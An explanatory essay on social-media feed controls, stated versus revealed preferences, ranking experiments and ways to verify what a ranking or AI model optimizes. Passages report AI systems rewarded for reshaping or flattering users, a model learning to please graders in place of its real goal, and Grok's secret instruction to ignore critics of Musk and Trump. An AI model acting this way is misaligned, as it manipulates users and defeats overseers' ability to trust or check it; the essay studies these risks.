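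Whether a relapse is a fault depends on the person. Someone who has tired of cooking videos and later enjoys one may be glad to see more, but someone trying to give up betting would want TikTok to keep applying their earlier objection even if they watch a betting video in a moment of weakness. TikTok cannot tell these two people apart by what they watch, which supports Trattner's argument that a deliberate correction should hold until the user withdraws it.

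Piotr Sapiezynski, one of the researchers, told the university's news site that a button that doesn't work as labeled would violate the DSA. The results give limited support for finding a violation, because the topic declined in every run while accounts were using the button. The button's weaker point seems to be how long its effect lasts. The accounts were also simpler than people, who might develop a new interest and so help the feed replace the old topic.

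### Facebook's "See less" setting for ads

Facebook lets people mark an advertising topic "See less". *Why am I Still Seeing This* (Castleman and Korolova, 2024) tested this setting with 201 users, each assigned to one of two topics that can distress people, parenting or weight control. A randomly chosen part of each group marked its topic "See less". Everyone sent in the ads they saw, in three rounds about a week apart. The table shows the average share of ads related to the topic, counting partly related ads as half.

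| Topic and group | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| Parenting, setting unchanged | 13.0% | 19.1% |
| Parenting, "See less" | 16.3% | 13.9% |
| Weight control, setting unchanged | 2.9% | 16.1% |
| Weight control, "See less" | 3.8% | 11.4% |

The researchers had asked participants who saw no related ads to visit the websites of advertisers such as Pampers and WeightWatchers, which probably explains some of the increases. For both topics, people who used the setting did somewhat better than those who did not, but the difference could be due to chance. Castleman and Korolova conclude that the setting is ineffective. Because each person supplied at most 22 ads, it is safer to conclude only that the setting had no large effect. For parenting, the groups' changes differed by a little over half an ad in seven, which might be a real benefit that the study was too small to confirm.

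Their explanation for the weak result is plausible. "See less" stops advertisers from choosing people by their interest in a topic. Meta's newer advertising tools predict who will respond without the advertiser naming any interest, so opting out of a topic may have little effect. If that is right, a provider can make a control nearly useless by redesigning another part of the system, without changing the button or its label.

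### Newer controls that accept words

There is less independent evidence on controls such as Instagram's Your Algorithm, where people name the topics they want. Guo and colleagues published the most detailed figures, which come from Meta's staff. A randomized trial that Gauthier (2026) registered in July, *Curating your Feed*, should help. Gauthier will recruit between 1,000 and 5,000 American Instagram users aged 18 to 35, show half of them how to use two of the app's built-in tools, and examine their feeds, well-being and political attitudes about six weeks later. The trial has not reported results.

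A control that takes written instructions can also fail because the instructions are incomplete or unclear. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (Popowski, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared custom Bluesky feeds that people described themselves with feeds based on an interview that drew out gaps and borderline cases. People significantly preferred the feeds from the interview. Someone who asks for news about housing, for example, may not consider whether that includes advertisements for apartments until asked.

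### How many people opt out

*Contesting personalized recommender systems* (2024) surveyed 6,217 people in Brazil, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Britain and the United States in late 2022 about whether they would give up personalization if they could. About 56% preferred one of two kinds of personalized feed, 19.4% preferred a feed without personalization, and 24.7% did not know. The share preferring no personalization varied little between platforms, from 16.1% for the Chinese video app Kwai to 20.9% for Facebook.

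The figure of about 20% could be too high, because people often don't do what they tell a survey they would do. It could also be too low, because the survey described the alternative as content "presented randomly", which is less attractive than anything the platforms offer, and gave people no way to choose posts from friends in date order. People who knew more about how platforms personalize content were more likely to opt out, so lack of knowledge may also lower the figure.

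Actual use would be better evidence than intentions. The platforms know how many Europeans have switched to a non-profiled feed and how many went back, but Articles 27 and 38 of the DSA do not require them to publish either number. The yearly audits mostly check whether an option exists and works, rather than how many people use it. Solarova and colleagues criticize the audits for overlooking whether people understand the controls and notice any change in what they see.

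Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Compass*, note that only a small fraction of people on platforms with custom feeds ever build one. This is weak evidence about demand, because one maker can serve thousands of subscribers. A better measure would be how many people regularly read a feed made by someone other than the platform. Social Media Today predicted of Your Algorithm that "people won't use it, of course", but offered no figures.

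### How the sign-up screen changes the choice

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, found that only about a quarter of social media users say they have ever used content controls. Its researchers and the Behavioural Insights Team built an imitation social network called WeConnect to learn how much the design of a control matters. While signing up, 3,500 British adults chose between "All content types" and "Reduced sensitive content" on one of five randomly assigned versions of the screen (Shakhina, Skotida and colleagues, 2025, *How does the design of social media content controls shape users' choice?*).

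| Version of the screen | Chose reduced sensitive content |
|---|---|
| Nothing selected in advance, examples behind a "Learn more" link | 24.4% |
| "All content types" selected in advance | 14.9% |
| Examples of sensitive content visible on the screen | 29.4% |
| Short tutorial that people had to complete | No clear difference from 24.4% |
| Short tutorial that people could skip | No clear difference from 24.4% |

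Only five people who saw the first version clicked "Learn more", and 73% of those who could skip the tutorial did so. Pre-selecting an option had by far the largest effect. The comparisons in the table were exploratory, and the researchers did not correct them for the number of versions they tested. With such a correction, the effect of the pre-selected option would remain statistically significant, but the effect of the visible examples would not.

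The experiment mainly tested whether people would undo a choice that the screen's design had pushed them into. Participants scrolled through 24 posts. Twelve of these contained hate, violence or misinformation if the participant had chosen all content, and two did if the participant had chosen the reduced version. Participants could then change the setting with one click. When no option was preselected, 87% kept their choice, and none of the other versions of the screen differed significantly. Contrary to the researchers' expectation, people were not significantly more likely to change their setting when "All content types" had been preselected.

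Shakhina and colleagues suggest that some people have no strong preference between the two settings and might prefer a more specific tool, such as hiding one post. That fits the results, but the experiment may have made the choice seem less important than it is. Participants spent a few minutes on a fake network with invented posts, and the researchers left out the most extreme material for ethical reasons. Participants who switched from all content to the reduced version most often did so because something had upset them.

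### Compass, a test of reminders

If people neglect controls because of poor design, a better design should increase their use. Barua and colleagues tested this with Compass, a browser extension for YouTube Shorts, the site's short-video feed. People tell Compass what they want to see more of or avoid, as on an ordinary settings page. While they scroll, it also asks whether a video fits one of their preferences and suggests new preferences based on their reactions. Somebody who watches several video-game clips and then dislikes one may see a suggestion to avoid video games.

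Compass also acts without further instructions. It checks the past 48 hours of the feed, and if fewer than 6% of videos match something the user wants more of, it searches for such videos and simulates watching and liking them in a background tab. This leads YouTube to recommend more of them. If YouTube responds too slowly, Compass inserts matching videos into the feed itself. It also removes videos that match an "avoid" preference before the user reaches them.

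The researchers gave Compass to eight people and a simpler version to seven. The simpler version had the same kind of preferences page but adjusted YouTube's recommendations only when the user added a preference or pressed a button. Participants used their version for up to five half-hour sessions over ten days.

| Measure | Compass | Simpler version |
|---|---|---|
| Refinements to preferences, per person | 11.50 | 0.14 |
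| Videos matching a "see more" preference | 49.3% | 20.3% |
| Watch time spent on those videos | 58.7% | 21.0% |
| Sense of control over the feed, out of 7 | 5.28 | 4.19 |
| Rounds of simulated watching, per person | 21.5 | 5.9 |

The average of 0.14 represents a single refinement by one of the seven people. Both groups created similar numbers of preferences, so those with the simpler version were willing to say what they wanted, but they didn't return to the settings page, and one forgot that the system existed. With Compass, 73 of the 92 refinements were made in the feed, where the extension prompts users for them. This supports the claim that people will keep their preferences up to date if they can do so while scrolling.

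The improvement in the feed had a different cause. Compass users had better-matched feeds from the start, before they had made many refinements, and the researchers attribute the gain largely to the automatic simulations. People with the simpler version pressed the button to adjust their feeds fewer than two times each on average, although their feeds matched their wishes less well. So the study supports software that carries out people's wishes unprompted at least as much as it supports reminding people to express them. It found no significant difference for "avoid" preferences, which the buttons on YouTube and TikTok are meant to serve.

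A study of fifteen people can detect only very large differences. The gap in refinements is unlikely to be due to chance, but the true effect could easily be half or twice as large. Participants also rated their scrolling as more purposeful with Compass, but the sample is too small to show whether that difference is real. The researchers recruited mainly young adults through personal connections at a university, paid them $80 each and asked them to watch on a computer. People who install nothing, receive no money and scroll on a phone might dismiss the prompts after a week. Barua and colleagues call the results suggestive rather than definitive.

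### Indifference or poor design

Two common explanations for low use are that people do not care enough to bother, and that the controls are hidden, weak and tiring, so even people who care give up.

The surveys show that hiding the controls matters. In the American survey by Liu and colleagues, 44% of people did not know about YouTube's "Not interested" button. Of those who knew about it and had received unwanted recommendations, 83% had used it to get rid of them. 65% did not know about the "Don't recommend channel" button, and 81% of the comparable group had used it. If everyone were equally willing to use the buttons, ignorance would be the main obstacle. But the people who find a button are probably the ones who care most, so telling everyone else about it would have a smaller effect than these percentages suggest.

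Mozilla's experiment avoids that problem because it made giving feedback easier for randomly chosen people. YouTube's own feedback tools took at least two clicks from a recommendation, while the button in Mozilla's extension took one. People with the button gave feedback about 80 times per 1,000 videos watched, compared with 37 times for people without it. That difference could be due to chance, because a few people gave very large amounts of feedback. When the researchers left out everyone who had given feedback more than 50 times, the rates were 50 and 23, and the difference was statistically reliable. People who did not care would probably not have doubled their feedback just because it took fewer clicks. But the participants were volunteers who had installed a tool for reporting videos they regretted watching, so they cared more than most users.

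Apple made a similar change on the iPhone that involved a much broader public. For years, the setting to limit ad tracking was in a menu, and most owners left it alone. In 2021 Apple began requiring apps to ask each person for permission to track them, and by most counts a majority of those asked refused. The comparison is limited because refusing a personalized feed changes what people see, while refusing tracking has almost no effect they notice.

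Weak controls also discourage use. Mozilla surveyed 2,757 of its participants and found that people felt the buttons changed nothing and resorted to trial and error. If people stop using a control because it does little, a provider that judges controls by how often they are used may wrongly conclude that people never wanted it. The tests on TikTok suggest that even a button that works may need repeated use, which only the most determined people will keep up.

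The Ofcom experiment is the best evidence that users are indifferent. People saw the choice, could change it with one click after reading the posts, and mostly left it as it was. Many people seem not to mind which of two broad settings they have. This indifference does not extend to every control, since someone can be indifferent to a general filter for sensitive content and still feel strongly about seeing diet advertisements.

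People may also ignore a control because they want a different one. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, appears to accept that Your Algorithm is underused partly because it is hard to find. The Next Web's *Instagram wants to make algorithm customisation a core part of the app* (2026) reports that in June 2026 he showed ways of moving it out of the settings, such as a menu that appears when people pull down on the feed. According to Net Influencer's *Instagram Tests New Ways to Surface 'Your Algorithm' Controls*, the most popular replies asked instead for a feed of the accounts people follow. Commenters are not a representative sample, but these ones clearly care about what their feed shows, and easier access to a list of topics would not satisfy them.

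On balance, low use of today's controls is poor evidence that people are content with the provider's ranking. Some people probably are content, while others would take control if they could, and this probably varies from one control to another. The default setting is therefore especially important, because it applies to everyone who does not care enough to change it.

Meta could now measure how much design affects use of a non-profiled feed by comparing Dutch and Belgian users. Since the Amsterdam court ruled for Bits of Freedom, Dutch users have had a version that is easy to reach and stays on, while Belgian users have the older design. If the older design was the obstacle, the share of Dutch users on the feed should have risen after January 2026 while the Belgian share stayed about the same, whereas neither share should have changed much if people do not care. Meta has these numbers, and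 vetted researchers could apply for them under Article 40 of the DSA.

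## Which wishes should count when people say one thing and do another

Even if every control worked and everyone knew about it, some people would ask for explainers and then spend their time reading arguments. A provider that wanted to serve them would have to choose between their stated preferences (what they say they want) and their revealed preferences (what their behaviour seems to show they want).

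Both what people say and what they do can mislead. People click on things that annoy them, and they give survey answers that describe the reader they would like to be. Someone who asks for foreign news and then skips all of it may want to read it but be too tired in the evenings, or she may never have wanted it. Economists have usually trusted behaviour more, partly because answers can be a poor guide to what people do. Carroll and colleagues designed a score that adds the two together, but somebody still has to decide how much each should count.

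### A model with an impulsive side and a reflective side

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, imagine a party guest who has nearly emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping someone will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, the host would probably be right to refill it. Their model leaves out advertising and assumes that the platform wants only to make users happy, so any harm comes from misreading users' behaviour.

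A user of this platform sees one item after another. With probability p, an item appeals to the user's impulsive side, and the user moves on to the next item without deciding anything. Otherwise the reflective side decides whether to stay. It gets an average value of v from each item until it has had enough, which happens with probability 1 − q after each item. Viewing each item also means giving up W, the value of whatever else the person could be doing.

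The reflective side therefore wants 1/(1 − q) items on average. Once it has had enough, the impulsive side adds another p/(1 − p) items on average, which take time and give nothing back. For a person who opens the app and stays until the reflective side has had enough, this gives:

items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W · p/(1 − p)

Suppose v is 2 and W is 1.

| Feed | Items wanted | p | Items viewed | Net value |
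|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| More tempting | 10 | 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| More worthwhile | 18 | 0.5 | 19 | 17 |
| More tempting still | 10 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

Making the feed more tempting and making it more worthwhile both raise viewing from 11 items to 19. An A/B test that counted items would rate the two changes as equally successful, although the first nearly wipes out the value of a visit and the second nearly doubles it. In the last row, a visit would average 29 items and have a net value of −9. The user foresees this and stops opening the app, so engagement would climb and then suddenly collapse.

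Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the reflective side predicts its own lapses correctly. Someone who underestimates p would keep coming back and keep regretting it. They also treat the reflective side's wishes as the person's real ones, which is a moral judgement they cannot test with the model. But temptation does not always make a feed bad in their model. In the original feed, half the items appeal to the impulsive side, yet each visit includes only one wasted item.

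### What Twitter users said about their own feeds

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) asked people about tweets from their own feeds to find out how far the two kinds of preference diverge. In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown them. The researchers also gathered the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants saw the two sets mixed in random order. For each tweet, they rated the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also rated each tweet's partisanship and hostility to the other side, and said how it made them feel about each side.

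The table compares the engagement ranking with date order. Differences are in standard deviations, a measure of how much ratings vary from tweet to tweet. Researchers often call a difference of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

| Measure | Difference under engagement ranking |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the author's political opponents | +0.24 |
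| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Twitter's internal tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement ranking than with date order. When asked, people also slightly preferred the engagement ranking for tweets in general, but their answers about political tweets favoured date order, contrary to the behaviour in those tests.

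Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the same 20 or so tweets. They scored each answer as 1 for yes, 0 for indifferent and −1 for no, and kept each person's ten highest-scoring tweets. These tweets expressed more happiness, less anger and less partisanship than those in the engagement feed. They were also less hostile, but almost entirely because fewer of them attacked the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The drop in partisan tweets came mainly from removing those by the reader's opponents. The stated-preference feed did not differ significantly from the engagement feed in how it made people feel about either side.

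People may therefore endorse some of their bias on reflection. Milli and colleagues contrast their result with a Facebook study in which ranking by stated preference showed people less content from their own racial or religious group. Favouring one's own party may be a considered choice more often than favouring one's own race. Breaking ties in favour of non-hostile tweets greatly reduced hostility without showing people more from their own side, but it added a goal that the researchers had chosen.

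The test probably understates what stated preferences could do, because half of the tweets had already been selected based on engagement, and a larger pool might have contained more civil posts from the other side. But it also overstates their effect in practice, since the researchers had an answer for every tweet, while a platform has to predict most answers from a few surveys. The commercial obstacle may be smaller than it looks. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop where 18 experts from seven platforms agreed that using survey answers in ranking can make users more likely to return.

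The size of the gap also depends on which behaviour a platform counts. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), which the first section discussed, also recorded what participants did over the following 24 hours. They mostly liked and reposted posts that matched their values. Their replies matched their values much less closely, and Democrats' replies ran slightly against theirs. X's heavy weight on replies may therefore help explain why its ranking runs against users' values. The evidence for this is thin, since replies made up only 6.8% of reactions and the researchers could analyse reactions from only 149 people. If the explanation is right, X could bring its ranking closer to users' values by cutting the weight on replies, without surveying anyone.

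### What happened when researchers changed people's feeds

Surveys of single tweets cannot show how a different ranking affects people over time. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), working with Meta, tested this during the 2020 American election campaign. For *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, they switched consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the ranked feed to one in date order. These users spent substantially less time on both platforms. They saw more political and untrustworthy content and, on Facebook, less uncivil content. Their political knowledge, polarization and other key attitudes did not change significantly over three months.

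A companion experiment, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, cut the content that 23,377 Facebook users saw from like-minded sources by about a third. The cut had no detectable effect on eight measures of political attitudes. Together the two experiments suggested that a feed's ranking has little effect on people's politics, at least over a few months.

The Facebook and Instagram study only switched ranking off, for people who had used it for years. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) also tested switching it on. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned 4,965 American X users to the ranked feed or to date order for about seven weeks, regardless of which they had used before. Switching ranking off had no significant effect on attitudes, but switching it on made people use X more and moved them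 toward conservative positions by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined index. For example, 25% of those moved to the ranked feed called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on date order. Neither switch significantly changed people's wellbeing or hostility toward the other party.

Only about 1,200 participants had started on date order. They had chosen it themselves, so they may react differently from people who never changed the setting. The result also comes from X in 2023 and may not hold for a ranking that promotes both sides equally.

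In the most ambitious experiment so far, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to test five alternatives to the rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 American election. They assigned 9,386 people to one of the alternatives or to the platforms' own rankings. Two alternatives promoted constructive posts, and one of these also demoted insults and outrage. The other three added news from credible sources, posts that defied political stereotypes, or posts likely to interest both parties.

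On average, the alternatives narrowed the gap between how warmly people felt toward their own party and the other party by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, partly because people felt less warmly toward their own. Daily use fell by 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 on Reddit but rose by 19 on X. These changes are small, and the extension worked only on computers, but the rise on X suggests that other rankings can hold attention better than X's own.

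Participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.04 standard deviations on a four-question index. Most of this difference came from the feeds with added news or stereotype-defying posts. Yet adding news also produced one of the two clearest reductions in polarization. The other came from promoting constructive posts while demoting outrage, which did not significantly worsen people's experience. No participant had asked for a less polarizing feed. The researchers chose that goal for the good of society, and the results for the news feed show that it can conflict with what users enjoy.

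### A reminder to go to sleep

A platform can also try to serve people's better judgement directly. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes how one of China's largest short-video platforms tried to get its users to sleep more. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers it was late and they should go to bed. For eight days in the spring of 2022, the platform raised the ranking scores of these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random tenth of its users. The boost stopped for each user once they had received one reminder.

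Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. About 18% of the first group received a reminder, against 2% of the second. During the campaign, late-night use was 14.75% higher and total use 2.2% higher in the group with the boost. Late-night use was still about 4% to 7% higher in the eight weeks after the boost ended.

Luo and colleagues explain the effect as forced exploration. If a recommender underestimates how much someone likes celebrities, it rarely shows them, so it collects few reactions that could correct the mistake. The campaign forced the system to show them anyway. When viewers watched the reminders, the system took their attention as a sign of interest and later recommended more entertainment. Games, anime and sports all gained a larger share of people's feeds. The platform's score rises with predicted viewing time, likes and shares, so the system treated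 enjoyment of a bedtime reminder as a wish for more videos.

Random assignment makes the rise in use convincing, but the mechanism is less certain because the researchers inferred it from changes in what people saw and watched. They say the feed came to match users' hidden preferences better, but they detect those preferences through viewing. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the extra viewing could mean that the feed had become more worthwhile or only more tempting. For many people watching at three in the morning, temptation seems the likelier explanation. The platform might have avoided the problem by keeping reactions to the reminders out of the data that trained its recommender.

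### When the system changes what people want

Choosing between what people say and what they do is harder if the system influences both. In the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, people who switched on X's ranking became more likely to follow conservative activists. By the end, their date-ordered feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had used date order throughout. People kept following the accounts the ranking had led them to, which helps explain why switching it off changed so little.

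X's ranking had influenced which accounts users followed, though both the Australian plan and the comparison by Milli and colleagues treat a list of followed accounts as a record of deliberate choices. The new choices can still be genuine, since some users may be glad to have discovered these accounts, just as people are glad of a friend's recommendation.

Micah Carroll and several colleagues point out in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) that developers usually train AI systems as if people's preferences were fixed. If preferences can change, a system rewarded for satisfying someone may earn more by making that person easier to satisfy. This can happen even if no one at the company intends it. An assistant that learns from users' ratings has a similar incentive if people who are flattered come to expect flattery.

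Suppose a reader would rate a month of explainers 8 out of 10 and a month of angry posts 4. Explainers don't change her tastes, but after one month of angry posts she would rate each further month of them 9. A feed must show her only one of the two for a year, and it adds up her monthly ratings.

| Wishes that count | A year of explainers | A year of angry posts |
|---|---|---|
| Those she has at the start | 96 | 48 |
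| Those she has at the time | 96 | 103 |
| Those she has at the end | 96 | 108 |

A system that maximizes her ratings as she gives them would choose the angry posts, because eleven months at 9 more than make up for one month at 4. The result depends on how far ahead the system plans. Over five months both options total 40, and over any shorter period the explainers score higher. Carroll and colleagues found that limiting this horizon can reduce the incentive to change people, but only partly. A short-sighted system can still change people by accident, and it has more incentive to favour whatever tempts them now.

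### Wishes before, after or on reflection

Judging the feed by the wishes a reader had when she started using it protects her from changes she never agreed to. But it would rule out much of what people value in reading. Someone who has never heard jazz has no wish for it, and a person who joined a platform at 16 should not be held to the interests they had then. Most people also have no starting point free of influence, because earlier feeds have already affected what they want.

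Counting the wishes a user ends up with gives credit for learning, since a student who comes to love a subject can thank the teacher who insisted on it. But it also justifies manipulation that succeeds in changing what the user wants. A reader who has come to enjoy outrage through her feed will say she likes the feed, and someone who has become dependent on it may say the same.

The remaining standard is what she would want on reflection. Barua and colleagues distinguish reflective preferences from stated ones because people cannot always state their reflective preferences on demand. These preferences form, and may change, as a person considers her goals and how she wants to spend her time. This standard could include the jazz and exclude the compulsive scrolling. It comes closest to what most people mean by serving someone well, but nobody can directly observe what a person would want on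 reflection. Whoever asks the questions also influences the reflection, as Compass may do when it suggests preferences to its users. Earlier reading influences it too, because someone who reflects after a year of angry posts does so with the tastes she got from them.

A stricter rule would allow only changes that a person approves of both before and after. It would block the year of angry posts, but it would also block the jazz if she expected to hate it. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of defining a system's goal when preferences can change. Every one either permitted influence that people might not want or was too cautious to be useful.

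Since no standard settles which wishes should count, it helps to ask how a system changed them. The disclosure test for manipulation can be used here without deciding whether a person's earlier or later wishes matter more. Researchers could tell a random group of X users which accounts they had found through the ranking and what kinds of posts it favours, then count how many of those accounts they unfollow. Users who kept the accounts could reasonably claim to have chosen them. If many users dropped them, X could no longer treat the original follows as evidence of what those users wanted.

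## Whether anyone can verify what a system is optimizing for

Suppose X announced that it would rank posts by what each user would want on reflection. Users could not tell from the screen whether it had done so. To check, someone could examine X's documents, the code and settings its servers run, how the feed behaves, or what its trained models have learned to optimize for. A provider can pass one of these checks and still fail another.

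### Four levels of checking

Anyone can read a published objective, but X could announce a reply weight of 2 and use a weight of 10 in its feed. The angry post in the two-post example would then rank first, even though the announced formula ranks the explainer first.

Even if the servers use the published code and ranking weights, much of the feed's behaviour comes from its models' trained parameters. At a reply weight of 2, the explainer scores 0.24 and the angry post 0.21. If X retrained its model and the predicted chance of a reply to the angry post rose from 0.08 to 0.10, that post would score 0.25 and move to the top without any change to the code or ranking weights.

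Good behaviour in tests doesn't show for certain what a model has learned either. One assistant might learn to recommend the hotel that suits the traveller, and another to recommend whatever its graders approve of. As long as the graders judge hotels well, the two would give the same answers. They would differ only where graders are easy to fool, such as on hotels in a city none of them knows, so both would pass a test without such cases. Saying that a model pursues a goal, in this sense, means that the goal predicts what the model does in new situations.

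| What someone checks | Evidence needed | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Written objective | The published formula, rules or instructions | The provider runs something else |
| Code and settings in use | Inspection of the live servers, or a proof of what they run | Trained models behave in ways the code does not reveal |
| Behaviour | Tests with many accounts or prompts | The system acts differently in situations nobody tested |
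| Learned objective | Training data, the model's internals and tests in new situations | Existing methods can find a hidden goal but cannot rule one out |

### What X published and what it kept back

X, formerly Twitter, has gone further than any other large platform in publishing its code, so its releases are the best test of how much outsiders can learn that way. The 2023 release omitted the trained models, so the company suggested that outsiders train their own on simulated data. Narayanan's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute explains that this reveals little about which posts spread, because a model's behavior usually depends more on its training data than on its algorithm. The company also withheld most of the code for detecting posts that break its rules, because spammers could have used it to get around detection. This was a serious gap, since platforms increasingly demote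 borderline posts without telling anyone.

The published formula contained information that researchers wanted. A reply counted as much as 27 retweets, and a reply that the author answered counted as much as 75, according to *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics. The code also multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by 2 to 4. Narayanan warned that this did not necessarily mean two to four times the audience, because a higher score changes who reacts to a post, and those reactions change later scores. Only Twitter could measure the effect on audience. Readers also found labels in the code for whether an author was Elon Musk, a Democrat or a Republican. Twitter deleted the labels and said it had used them only to compile statistics, an explanation that outsiders could not check.

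In January 2026, Musk promised to release all the code that decides which posts and ads people see on X, and to repeat the release every four weeks with notes on what had changed, PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reports. X left the ranking weights out of the release that followed, citing "security reasons". In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, called the release "redacted" and said nobody could use it for an audit. Ruggero Lazzaroni, who simulates social networks at the University of Graz, had the code to run the algorithm but not the model it needs. By then X had also replaced much of its older ranking system with a neural network based on Grok, which moved more of the decisions into trained parameters. *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, from the German media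 research institute Leibniz-HBI, expresses doubt that publishing part of the code could settle the long-running accusation that X favours Musk and his allies.

In May, X (2026) added a version of the ranking pipeline that outsiders can run, with a small trained model. X trained this model on the same kind of engagement data as the live model, but it is smaller and doesn't keep learning from new data as the live model does. A researcher can feed both of our example posts to the public copy and see how it ranks them.

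The August release was much larger. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), a report on a Russian security news site, describes X's content filters, the working ranking weights, and the code X uses to train and run its live ranking model. X's head of product, Keith Coleman, said that people outside the company could run some of these systems themselves, including the ranker, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. But the training examples X supplied use synthetic data. *What's missing* (2026), an anonymous guide to the code, lists what X withheld, including the live model's trained parameters, the method for building a user's history, the prompts for an AI component called Grox, and the advertising auction, although Musk's promise in January had covered advertising posts. X had also replaced several severity thresholds with the placeholder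 9.99.

Even the published settings can be misread. Antipov reports that the multiplier for each further post by the same author decays by a factor of 0.5, with a floor of 0.25. The formula applies the decay only to the part above the floor, so the second post's multiplier is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625, the figure JOPR found by following the code. Someone who saw only the two settings might expect the second post to keep half its score.

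The release also includes rules that readers can look up but not easily test. After rumours spread that groups could reduce a post's reach by reporting it together, X said that a report affects ranking only if the person reporting the post saw it in their home feed. Reports from people who opened the post through a link in a group chat should therefore not affect its ranking. To confirm this on the live service, researchers would have to organize a mass report and compare the post's reach with that of similar posts.

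None of this shows that X's servers run the published code. The News International's *Elon Musk announces plan to open-source X codebase with 'no exceptions'* (2026) reports that Musk promised in July to open the codebase "with no exceptions" and to invite outside reviewers to confirm that it matches what X runs. *马斯克推动X全面开源，称“完全透明才能赢得信任* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, notes that ten days later X had still named no reviewers and described no procedure. The August release covered only the feed and its filters.

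Watching the feed from outside can't replace such a review. Researchers Timothy Graham and Mark Andrejevic found in 2024 that views of Musk's posts rose 138% from about July 13, the day someone shot at Donald Trump and Musk endorsed him. A secret change in the ranking could have caused the jump, but so could millions of people suddenly wanting to read Musk. Code that X published two years later doesn't show which happened, because it doesn't record what the servers ran that summer.

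### Proving which program is running

Cryptography can be used to check a program without seeing it. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short string computed from the model's parameters, the ranking weights and any hidden instruction. The string reveals nothing about them, but it no longer matches if the provider changes any of them. For each feed or answer, the provider then computes a zero-knowledge proof, which anyone can check to confirm that the committed program produced this output from these inputs. Daniel Kang and colleagues proposed this for Twitter within weeks of the 2023 release.

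Proofs are quick to check but slow to produce. In 2024, a system called zkLLM took just under 15 minutes to prove one pass through a language model with 13 billion parameters. A 2025 system, zkPyTorch, took about 150 seconds per token for a model with 8 billion parameters, on a single processor core. At that speed, a 300-token hotel recommendation would take 12.5 hours to prove. Spreading the work over many processors shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation. Researchers have been cutting these times every year, but the largest assistants are far bigger than the models in these tests.

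Feeds are easier to verify because part of the calculation is simple. A provider could commit to the predicted probabilities and prove only the last step, that a post's score is 0.05 + 10 × 0.08 = 0.85 and that the posts appear in order of score. This would take little computation and would reveal whether a provider advertised a reply weight of 2 while using 10, but not whether it inflated the predictions.

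Spot checks could reduce the number of proofs needed. The provider would record a commitment for every feed it serves, before knowing which feeds will be checked. A regulator would later pick some at random and demand proofs for those. If the provider had used a different program for 1% of feeds, 300 random checks would expose it with about 95% probability (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰).

Sealed hardware requires much less computation. Some processors can run a program in a protected area designed to keep the machine's operator from reading or altering it. The chip computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs it with a key the manufacturer built in. A user's phone can check the fingerprint against a public log of approved versions and refuse to send a question if it isn't listed. Apple has used such a system since 2024 for AI requests too demanding for an iPhone, and lets researchers inspect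 the software in the log. In a 2024 test of language models on Nvidia's H100 chip, the protection slowed typical queries by less than 7%.

If a provider included its hidden instruction in the fingerprint, an employee could not quietly change the instruction. Users' apps would reject the altered version until it appeared in the log, where anyone could notice the change. The provider could keep the text secret and still let people verify that it had not changed.

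The weakness is that the provider owns the machines. In October 2025, researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, which extracted the signing keys from current Intel and AMD systems using equipment that cost less than $1,000 and was attached to the server's memory. A dishonest operator could use such a key to vouch for software it was not running. Intel and AMD do not promise protection against someone with physical access to the server, such as the provider itself. Inspecting the data centre or having another company run the servers would reduce this risk.

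Cryptographic proofs and sealed hardware can show which program ran, but not whether its inputs were trustworthy. If the provider removes a post before ranking begins, a proof about the ranking of the remaining posts will still be valid. A model that has learned to favour one hotel chain would also pass verification, as long as it was the model the provider had committed to.

### How outsiders discovered Grok's instructions

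So far, outsiders have learned about changed instructions from slips in a system's behaviour, as happened repeatedly with Grok in 2025. The February instruction to ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump became public after someone asked Grok 3 who spread the most disinformation on X and the reasoning shown in the app mentioned it. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said an employee who had come from OpenAI added the instruction without asking anyone. He argued that the company had nothing to hide because users could see Grok's instructions, but they could see this one only because the model repeated it.

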